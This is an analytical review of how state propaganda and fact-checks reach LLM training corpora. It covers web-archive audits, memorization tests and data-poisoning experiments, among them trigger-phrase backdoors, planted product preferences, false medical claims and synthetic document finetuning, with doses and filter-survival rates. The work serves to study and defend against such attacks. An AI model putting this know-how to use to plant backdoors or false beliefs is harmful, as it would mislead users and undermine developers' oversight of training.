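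EFCSN (2024), the European association of fact-checkers, said its members had largely seen through the requests, and many had passed the emails to CheckFirst. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Jordi Ilić of the Croatian site Faktograf said the first few emails had seemed legitimate, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje called the emails "a pretty stereotypical bot job" and said the campaign's effect had declined because fact-checkers communicated quickly with each other. According to The New Arab, the fact-checking organisation Misbar received 13 requests on X in just over four months and said three times that it would look into them, but did not think its work had suffered.

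### Refutations as a measure of success

The SDA's files are the clearest evidence that propagandists can welcome a refutation. According to Baker and Bengani, a participant in a leaked chat noted that the story about Nikol Pashinyan's French villa had been so successful that the Armenian prime minister was forced to refute it. No one in the chat explained why this counted as a gain. The agency may have thought that the denial spread the story further, or just that it proved the story had reached its target.

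In an internal case study of the same story, the agency treated rebuttals as competition. It recorded that 17 "project contractors" had got the story 2 million views on social media, more than double its figure for posts that rebutted the story. The agency would have had no reason to compare the two if it had thought every rebuttal helped promote the story.

An earlier leak from 2024 shows a more systematic attempt to learn from fact-checkers. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) describes an undated SDA report on how far "Russian propaganda" had penetrated France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The SDA chose one IFCN fact-checker in each country, read all its posts from January to September 2023, and calculated what percentage dealt with the SDA's own material. It concluded that the campaign had succeeded in France and Germany, its two target countries, and recommended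 extending it to Italy and Spain.

This method uses fact-checks as a measure, but a poor one, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or easy to test, and their choices do not show how many people believe a story. The numbers were still useful to a contractor that wanted a larger project. The agency's staff also collected foreign press coverage of Doppelgänger from September 2023 for a report to showcase their work. In his reading of the 2024 files, the disinformation scholar Thomas Rid argued that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign one of its biggest boosts, because the agency could present it to its funders as proof of impact.

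### Whether anyone planned to reach models this way

No known document or investigation shows an operator using refutations to reach language models in particular. That part of the tactic is an inference from how models learn and how chatbots search. The SDA's targets for "training" AI platforms concern altered encyclopedia articles, not fact-checks or denials. The goals that Atanasova and colleagues attribute to Operation Overload all concern people, such as gaining publicity through controversy and using a "partially true" verdict to claim credibility. War on Fakes began nine months before ChatGPT was released.

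The GFCN comes closest to a link. EDMO found that the Pravda network had promoted both the GFCN and the forum where its founders presented it. However, the Pravda sites copy Russian state media in bulk, so they would probably have carried the announcement anyway. The head of TASS, Andrey Kondrashov, has said the GFCN uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent rather than proof of a working system, and Kondrashov was describing the use of AI to check claims, not an attempt to change models' answers.

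The inference is still reasonable. A blocklist of propaganda domains would exclude a Pravda page but keep a fact-check of the same story on a national news agency's website. Operation Overload's fakes are also mostly videos and images, which a text crawler cannot read. A fact-checker who describes such a video in detail, with names and places, may produce the fullest written version of the story. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it applies equally to false stories that no government invented.

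### The choice between publishing and staying silent

Fact-checkers knew long before chatbots that covering a falsehood can amplify it. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) recommends reporting on the operation only if it attracts real attention or changes tactics, or if large datasets reveal patterns that would help platforms detect it. Otherwise, articles about it could introduce the fakes to new readers and make the operation look more powerful than it is. ISD based this advice on the operation's small audience. It followed roughly 300 of the operation's accounts in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, and TikTok and Bluesky more than 90%. Analysts found no substantial genuine engagement with the posts that remained.

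Research on readers also gives some support to this view. According to Asmolov's literature review, fact-checks have measurable but generally modest effects, often miss the people most susceptible to a falsehood, and can leave "belief echoes", in which a claim continues to affect people who accept the correction.

The argument for publishing fact-checks is that if every fact-checker ignores a story, people who look it up may find a data void filled only by Telegram posts and Pravda copies. Removing posts from X or TikTok does not affect the Pravda websites. But fact-checkers cannot answer every story. The 32 organisations that contributed to EDMO's *Disinformation detected in the EU* (2026) published 1,361 fact-checks in June 2026, on all subjects. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network publishes that many articles in under four hours.

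ISD's test works well for human audiences but not for chatbots, because a crawler can collect a page that nobody has visited, and a search tool can retrieve it for the first person who asks about the subject. Low engagement is therefore a good reason to keep a fake off the front page, but a weaker reason to publish nothing about it. This leaves open whether the refutation might itself plant the claim in a model.

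As a compromise, CheckFirst's 2025 update warns journalists against reporting on isolated fakes and urges them always to describe the wider campaign. A single article about twenty fakes repeats each one less often than twenty separate articles would, and tells readers where the fakes came from. It may also be harder to find when someone searches for just one of the stories. Fact-checkers can reduce this problem by searching for the claim before deciding whether to publish. If reliable pages already answer it, another article adds little, but if only the operation's own pages appear, a short refutation is probably worth the risk.

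## Audits of web archives and training data

Before a model can learn from a page, whether propaganda or a fact-check, a crawler has to save it and a developer has to keep it in the training data. Anyone can search Common Crawl's archive by web address to check whether its crawler saved a page. In its April 2026 audit, DFRLab looked up the Pravda network's main English-language site and found that the entire archive contained 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

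DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a list of page addresses that lets crawlers collect articles without finding links to each one. Common Crawl also began to save the site's pages much faster in November 2024, probably because its crawler had started to rank the domain higher. Common Crawl prioritizes sites near the core of the web's link structure, so links from other websites may have contributed, including those in articles that debunked the network.

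Even so, 40,000 pages is a small number. The network's site aimed at the United States published that many articles every 23 days at the rate the American Sunlight Project measured in early 2025. Even if all 40,000 pages were in Common Crawl's October 2026 release, they would make up about one in 54,000 of its 2.16 billion pages. DFRLab calls the figure "paltry" next to the whole archive, but concludes that so much overt propaganda will almost certainly skew models' future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A count of archived pages cannot support that conclusion, because it does not show how many pages remain after filtering or what a model learns from them.

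### Counts in filtered training data

Russian state media reach training data in much larger quantities through their own websites than through the Pravda network. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public training corpus made by filtering Common Crawl. Its English part contained 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, including some repeats because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages DFRLab found in the unfiltered archive. The Pravda network's English copies of articles from outlets such as TASS therefore add little to what crawlers already collect from the original source. Its copies of Telegram posts, which make up most of its output, are more likely to be new.

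State media from all countries together made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share was much higher in languages with little text online, at 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian. In both languages, nearly 60% of the state media pages came from government-controlled outlets rather than independent public broadcasters.

An earlier search for the Pravda network itself produced much larger numbers than DFRLab's. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Nicolò Brandizzi compiled a list of 306 domains from the work of DFRLab and Recorded Future and looked for them in 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024. He found 3,783 documents from 2013, 879,992 from 2020 and 1,966,501 from 2024. Ukrainian and Slovak each accounted for about 34%, followed by Portuguese, German and Czech. He left out English because he lacked the computing power.

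Many of these documents probably have nothing to do with the network. The earliest founding date researchers give for it is 2014, and most of its foreign-language sites are much newer. Brandizzi first searched for every address containing "pravda", the Russian word for "truth", which also appears in the names of unrelated news outlets such as Ukrainska Pravda in Kyiv and the daily Pravda in Bratislava. If his final list still included such outlets, they would explain both the early documents and the large shares of Ukrainian and Slovak. He also describes the growth since 2013 as fivefold, but his totals imply an increase of about 520 times since 2013 and 2.2 times since 2020.

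Brandizzi acknowledges that much of the material is not propaganda. He used a model that measures similarity in meaning to compare the documents with phrases such as "NATO aggression" and "staged massacre", and classified about 2.68% as hardcore propaganda. If the share were the same in 2024, about 53,000 of that year's documents would fall into this category. Even these could include refutations, because an article denying that a massacre was staged is also close in meaning to "staged massacre".

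Brandizzi then searched Nemotron, a corpus that Nvidia had filtered and sorted by quality. The low-quality part contained 6,920 documents from the listed domains, or 2 per million, and the high-quality part contained 21,998, or 30 per million. He suggests that quality filters may miss subtle propaganda. But if many of the documents were ordinary newspaper articles, even a good filter would have put them in the high-quality part.

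Searching by domain also misses copies on other websites. Waight and colleagues avoided this by comparing the text itself. They searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for documents that shared long sequences of words with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts or 198,872 articles from an official app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Excluding domains, as *TildeOpen LLM* describes for the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions, would therefore leave most such copies in the data.

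The share also varied greatly by subject. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's website, the highest rates were for terms related to Communist Party plenums. A small share of a corpus can therefore be a large share of the training text on one topic. However, these figures describe a huge domestic press that Chinese people read and quote every day. Waight and colleagues think its influence on models has so far been unintentional. Articles from a covert network with few readers are less likely to be copied so widely.

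### From archived to learned

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so DFRLab tested whether Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base could reproduce known articles. A base model has gone through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into an assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab entered the opening sentence of an article and compared the model's continuation with the original. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the article was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce so many words in the right order by chance.

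DFRLab could not use this test on the Pravda network because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab chose the model because few developers release base models of that size, and acknowledged that it was about two generations behind the leading systems. The audit therefore shows that Common Crawl contains Pravda pages, but not that any model has learned from them.

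DFRLab instead tested older material from other sources. In January 2023, RT published an article promoting the false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved it at least 17 times that year, and Meta's model reproduced it almost verbatim. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving is the likely reason. Repeated copies of a page can remain in training data if a developer removes duplicates only within each crawl, as FineWeb does, but Meta uses its own methods. The model may therefore have been trained on fewer than 17 copies, or on more if other websites republished the article.

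The result was different for Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelgänger operation. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's content. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them, since models mostly memorize text they see many times. A model can pick up a claim or a point of view from articles it cannot recite, so a failed completion does not prove that the pages had no influence.

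Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on their own websites, failed at an earlier stage. Many of its pages load their article text with a script, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the pages DFRLab checked were empty in the archive. But Glassbridge sites also carried paid press releases as ordinary text, and the model completed one of these almost exactly. In it, the state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War. Press releases usually appear on many sites at once, so the model may have learned it from another site.

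These few examples show that archived propaganda can end up in a model but does not always. They do not show how often this happens, and DFRLab reports no comparison with ordinary news articles of the same age. Waight and colleagues compared 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media with 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave commercial models the first half of each phrase and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state media phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

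Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated the test with models from 2026 and found much higher rates. Changes in the procedure could explain some of the difference. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment and could give longer answers. The test also counts a phrase as memorized if the model's ending is less than 40% different from the original, which is looser than the near-verbatim match in DFRLab's RT example. But the rate for state media phrases was again at least as high as the rate for general web text, and this comparison is less sensitive to such changes because both sets were tested the same way.

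A model that completes RT's story might still describe it as false when a user asks about it, so the completion test doesn't show whether the model would present the story as true. The test would also work on a memorized fact-check, including the false claim in its headline.

### The chance that a planted comment survives

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, estimates how likely a comment on someone else's website is to reach a training corpus, whereas DFRLab worked backwards from a finished model. The researchers multiplied three probabilities: that a page has comments, that the comment's text survives extraction from the page code, and that the page then passes the filters.

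They examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers that favoured one company over another. The text extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then went through the filters used for Olmo 3's training data. General rules on things like length and repetition kept 28.8%, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together these filters passed 5.5% of the pages. The full calculation is:

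0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

If someone tried to comment on every page in the crawl, the comment would reach the corpus on about one page in 740. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. Among pages that have them, about one comment in 25 gets through. Real comments did slightly better, with 7.2% of pages passing the filters. Having a model repeatedly revise the planted comments to improve their chances did not significantly increase their survival rate.

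Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of a much smaller finished corpus. A page also counts as poisoned if it contains a single planted comment, on average 37.5 words long, whereas a Wikipedia document is a whole article. The comments would be far less prominent if measured in words.

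The estimate also assumes that anyone can post on every page with comments. In the researchers' larger survey of comment systems, only about 23% of such pages let people comment without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they passed the later steps at the same rate, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

The researchers simulated all the injections to avoid harming real websites. They posted test comments only on sites they had set up themselves, where the comments appeared as expected. The estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filters that don't show up in the page code, or for moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives. It also applies to only one set of filters. Still, a propagandist who succeeded on a tiny fraction of a very large number of pages would place many documents in the corpus. The study also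 includes training runs in which small models shifted towards the favoured company.

Advertisements did not give the attacker a way to plant text. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Most of the slots were empty because, as on the Glassbridge pages, a script fills them only when a browser opens the page. The researchers also ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, but browsers keep most advertisements in separate frames, and the little text that appeared on the pages themselves did not come from advertisers.

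Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. To test whether this removes planted material, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase, in the style of Wikipedia, 300 documents containing planted comments. The claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of them. Strings of random characters, which other attackers have used to make models produce nonsense, survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes text that looks strange but keeps most claims written in ordinary language, as propaganda usually is.

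### How fact-checks would fare

No study appears to have measured how many fact-checks pass through the same steps, so any answer is partly inference. Most fact-checks are ordinary news articles in clear prose, so the filters should generally keep them. Fake fact-checks written in the same style should pass just as easily.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, searched for the phrase "vaccines cause autism" in part of a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Of the nine passages they print, five reject the claim, two assert it and two describe court cases about it, so both assertions and refutations had passed the filter. The search engine picked passages for their similarity to the phrase, so they do not show how common each kind is in the corpus.

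The larger difference may arise before filtering, because reputable publishers often refuse AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in FineWeb. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold as publishers opted out, while the number from government-controlled outlets fell much less. By mid-2025, government-controlled outlets supplied 93% of the English state media pages, or 82% under an older classification of the outlets.

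Neither study looked at fact-checkers separately, and some fact-checkers may welcome crawlers. But many fact-checks appear on the websites of newspapers and news agencies, so the publisher's restrictions on crawlers would cover them too. A corpus could then contain a fabricated story but not the article that refutes it.

Deduplication could have the opposite effect, because it removes the Pravda network's identical copies of a story but not articles that fact-checkers write independently. If five fact-checkers investigate the story, all five articles can stay. The finished corpus may therefore contain more refutations than assertions of some fabricated stories, even if the assertions were far more common online.

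Rewriting poses a separate risk to fact-checks, because a model that condenses one could keep the claim and drop the verdict. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Graf and colleagues tested whether a planted claim survived rewriting, but their documents contained no refutations of it.

The closest evidence on how the mix of assertions and refutations affects models comes from medicine. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) chose twelve disputed or debunked medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. They estimated how many documents in open training corpora supported or refuted each claim, and questioned models trained on those corpora. A non-negligible share of the documents supported the claims, and models could repeat them. The study covered only twelve claims, and because it did not vary the mix of documents, it cannot show whether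 refutations counteract assertions or add to their effect.

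## Training experiments on how much false text it takes

Training experiments can show what false text does to a model, which archive audits cannot. By varying the amount of false text, researchers can also estimate the smallest amount that has an effect. The amounts in published experiments range from less than a thousandth of a percent of the training text to all of it, partly because the experiments planted different things.

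### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The best-known figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The team wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model would write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

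In the main comparison, 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while 100 did not work. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The largest should therefore have needed far more poisoned documents if success depended on their share of the training text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

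The pattern also held for other backdoors. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers finetuned already-trained assistants to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed.

This is strong evidence about backdoors, but responding to a trigger phrase is different from believing a claim. The trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in the training text except the poisoned documents, so the model learns what follows it from those documents alone. The claim that saboteurs cut the cables of the Tarnholt bridge would have to compete with reports of the inspectors' findings. A backdoor also has no effect until someone enters the trigger, whereas a propagandist wants to influence answers to ordinary questions.

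Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the finetuning that follows pretraining. They also left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned text. When they continued training the model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

The 250-document figure is easy to mistake for a general threshold and misapply to propaganda. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* uses it to estimate that an attacker would need to comment on between 100,000 and a million web pages to get enough poisoned pages into a corpus. That estimate makes sense for a backdoor, but experiments without a trigger, including the paper's own, are a better guide for a false claim or a biased opinion.

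### False claims without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran one of the first such experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of their four attacks used triggers. The fourth, which they called belief manipulation, aimed to change what the model said to all users. It covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether the Nile or the Yangtze is longer. The poisoned documents were conversations in which an assistant always gave the attacker's answer, which was wrong for the factual comparisons.

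The researchers then turned the models into assistants through finetuning and preference training, and tested them with reworded questions. They counted the attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the alternative. The attack still had a measurable effect after the later training. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model generated an answer that Texas was slightly smaller, with invented areas for both states.

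However, the experiment used a lot of poisoned text. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, it amounted to 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided it evenly. Zhang and colleagues also found that a backdoor could survive when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, but this was the backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. The poisoned text also consisted of chat transcripts, so it resembled the conversations that assistants later train on more than it resembled a news article.

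Alber and colleagues at New York University tested much smaller amounts of medical misinformation in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. They then used these articles to replace some of the genuine text on these subjects in The Pile, a public training corpus. They started with 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields, then tried smaller amounts.

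In one of the smallest tests, 2,000 false articles about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the harmful answers were responses to adversarial prompts, so the increase could differ for ordinary users. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of false text, but does not say how often an unpoisoned model was wrong.

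This is the most relevant result for propaganda, because the false articles contained ordinary claims with no trigger, and the corpus still held plenty of accurate text about medicine. It shows that a small share of false text can have a measurable effect, but the effect was modest, and the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Tangermann's claim that "the entire thing falls apart" at this dose is hard to reconcile with either the modest effect or the benchmark scores. The unchanged scores are still worrying, because a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the misinformation.

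### How much survives instruction training

Graf and colleagues measured the effect of planted text before and after instruction training, the finetuning that teaches a model to respond to users. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers, put 40 into the training text and kept 20 for testing. They counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the company the planted text favoured than to the same answer with the names swapped.

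Models trained without planted text chose the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, by its share of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
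| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction training, a dose of 0.1% shifted every model by about 20 points. Instruction training, which contained no planted text, removed much of that shift. At this dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model kept somewhat more at the lower doses, about a fifth at 0.001%. But with only 20 test questions per pair of companies, a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise.

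The format of the planted text also mattered. The table shows results for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Text without the user and assistant labels was closer to an ordinary web page. It worked almost as well before instruction training, but after that training it no longer had an effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Other experiments do not support a general rule that instruction training removes more of the planted content from larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not repair the models that Alber and colleagues had trained on medical misinformation. A slight preference between two car makers may be easier to remove than a false medical claim. No one in these studies trained a model as large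 as the leading commercial ones.

### Replacing a fact the model already knows

The companies in these comparisons were close rivals, and the clean models had little preference between them. Many false claims, however, contradict something the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether repetition could replace such knowledge. They continued the pretraining of finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as developers do to update a model with recent text. The new text consisted entirely of statements about 52 simple facts, in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. Some statements gave the correct answer, for example that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as the tiger.

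When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The paper's abstract says that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55% of answers, but when 50% of the statements were false, the rate was only about half that.

These percentages are not comparable with the 0.001% in the medical experiment, because Churina and colleagues used no text on other subjects. A share of 10% means one false statement for every nine true ones about the same facts. A propagandist could reach that ratio with a handful of pages on an obscure subject, but would need an enormous number for the capital of France, which was one of the facts tested. The experiment is most useful for showing how models respond to a mix of true and false statements about the same facts. Even when half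 the statements were false, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, possibly because they had already learned the correct one.

The models often kept preferring the correct answer for a long time and then switched within a short stretch of training. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues estimate this at roughly 100,000 tokens, although their settings allowed for up to a million. The new answers carried over only partly to Russian, where the models gave an unclear answer more often than the planted one.

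Training on the false statements also harmed the models' other abilities. Early in training, models could justify a false answer coherently, but later their explanations broke down into repetition. Their scores on a test of everyday reasoning fell sharply, while those of control models trained only on true statements fell slightly. A real operation would probably not cause this damage, because its text would make up a much smaller part of any update.

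### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning also starts with a finished model, but uses a wider range of documents. For each false claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then generated documents consistent with that description, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetuned the 70-billion-parameter assistant Llama 3.3 on the mixture. Their main runs used 40,000 generated documents for each of 24 false claims.

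To find out how few documents were enough, the researchers repeated the training with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the models answered in line with most of the plausible claims when asked about them directly. For less plausible claims, and on harder tests, belief kept increasing with more documents.

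Sutradhar and Roger used fewer documents per claim and got weaker results. They finetuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 40 false facts at once. It treated the facts as true 8% of the time after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. The gain between 100 and 500 was small, but the larger model in Slocum and colleagues' experiment kept improving well beyond that range. The point at which extra documents stop helping may therefore depend on the model or on the variety of the documents.

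The variety of documents mainly affected how widely a model applied the claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of a single description with documents written from many different prompts. When asked directly, models gave the false answer about equally often in both cases. But models trained on varied documents were much more likely to use the claim in indirect tests, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

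A network that copies one article many times may therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without teaching it to reason from the claim. Repeating a smaller set of documents still worked for plausible claims. But for one of the least plausible claims, belief was 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents, compared with 80% when they used 40,000 different ones.

Attributing the documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. The apparent credibility of the sources might matter more if the documents disagreed with each other, but in this experiment they all supported the same claim.

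How plausible the claim was before training mattered much more. The researchers tested four kinds of claim:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join BRICS in January 2025
- false but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
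- obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

Before finetuning, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this explained about 60% of the variation in how successfully the claims were planted. Asking the model to rate how plausible a claim was predicted success less well.

The researchers also looked for signs of belief in the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to use this activity to tell true statements from false ones. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. A stricter classifier, trained specifically to detect implanted claims, could still identify most of them. But it could not distinguish any of the claims about events after the training data ended, or three of the five about earlier events,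 from genuine knowledge.

Invented news stories belong to these two groups. A story about a politician's secret villa doesn't contradict what a model has learned unless its training covered the politician's property, so the story is easier to plant than a false law of physics. However, the score for events after the training data ended partly reflects the choice of examples. Many of the true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the model treated the false versions as plausible even before finetuning.

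A model that repeats a claim may still make little use of it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), models trained on 1,000 false statements per fact almost always preferred the false answer when asked directly, but choices based on the planted facts increased by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

### What 40,000 pages amount to

The roughly 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl would make up 0.002% of a crawl of 2 billion pages. If each page had about 500 tokens, like the generated articles in the experiments by Alber et al. and Slocum et al., they would total 20 million tokens. The table compares this with the amounts of false text used in the experiments, by token count and by share of the training text.

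| Experiment | Planted content | Dose in tokens | Dose as a share | 40,000 pages, by tokens | 40,000 pages, by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.00016% | 48 times the dose | 12.5 times |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model, lowest dose | Preference for a company | about 520,000 | 0.001% | 38 times | 2 times |
| Alber and colleagues, low dose | Vaccine misinformation | 1 million | 0.001% | 20 times | 2 times |
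| Slocum and colleagues | One false claim | 1–5 million | about 50% | 4 to 20 times | 1/25,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 100 comparisons | 100 million | 0.1% | 1/5 | 1/50 |

The 40,000 pages contain more tokens than every dose except that of Zhang and colleagues, who divided theirs among 100 comparisons. As a share of the training data, the pages only slightly exceed the dose in the medical experiment and fall far short of the dose in synthetic document finetuning. Someone could therefore choose an experiment and a measure to argue either that the network has already published more than enough or that it has published far too little.

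Both comparisons also assume that all 40,000 pages make the same claim, but the pages cover thousands of stories. The invented phone call between Zelensky and the Belgian prime minister appeared on twenty Pravda sites, or about 10,000 tokens at 500 tokens a page. That is a fortieth of the amount Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor and a hundredth of the amount used in the medical experiment. A broad narrative, such as that Ukraine's army is collapsing, could run through thousands of pages and come much closer to the amounts that worked. Through training, the network is therefore more likely to influence a model's general picture of the war than to plant a particular story.

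Filtering can reduce the number of propaganda pages in a corpus without reducing their share of it. The developers of Olmo 3 kept about one in eighty of the web documents they started with. At that rate, only 500 of the network's 40,000 pages would remain, but those pages would still make up 0.002% of the corpus. Filtering that cannot distinguish propaganda from other text therefore offers some protection if the number of documents matters, but if the share matters, a filter helps only when it removes propaganda at a higher rate than other text.

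Whether larger models are safer also depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the training text or a certain number of documents. Alber and colleagues calculated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, according to TechSpot. They scaled up their 2,000 articles in proportion to the training text, keeping the share at 0.001%. The same method gives 200,000 articles for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. If the number of documents matters instead, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, 2,000 might be enough for either model.

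The results of Graf and colleagues offer a rough test of whether the effect of planted opinions depends more on the number of planted tokens or on their share of the training data. The 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000 planted tokens at a dose of 0.001%, and the smallest model saw about 260,000 at a dose of 0.01%. Despite the tenfold difference in share, the two models shifted by similar amounts before instruction training, 11.1 and 9.5 points. This suggests that the number of tokens mattered more. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000 planted tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000, so the other training text may also have diluted the effect somewhat. After instruction training, the larger models had lost most of the effect.

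For false claims, a more useful third measure may be how much of the text on the same subject repeats the claim and how much contradicts it. The poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment were practically the only ones that contained the trigger, so adding clean text about other things did not contradict what the model learned from them. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, true and false statements about the same facts competed directly, and the ratio between them made a large difference. If this carries over to pretraining, a few hundred pages could matter on a subject that nobody else has written about, while 40,000 might achieve little on a subject that newspapers cover every day. The clearest test would be to vary the number of false documents in pretraining and the amount of accurate text on the same subject independently, which none of these experiments did.

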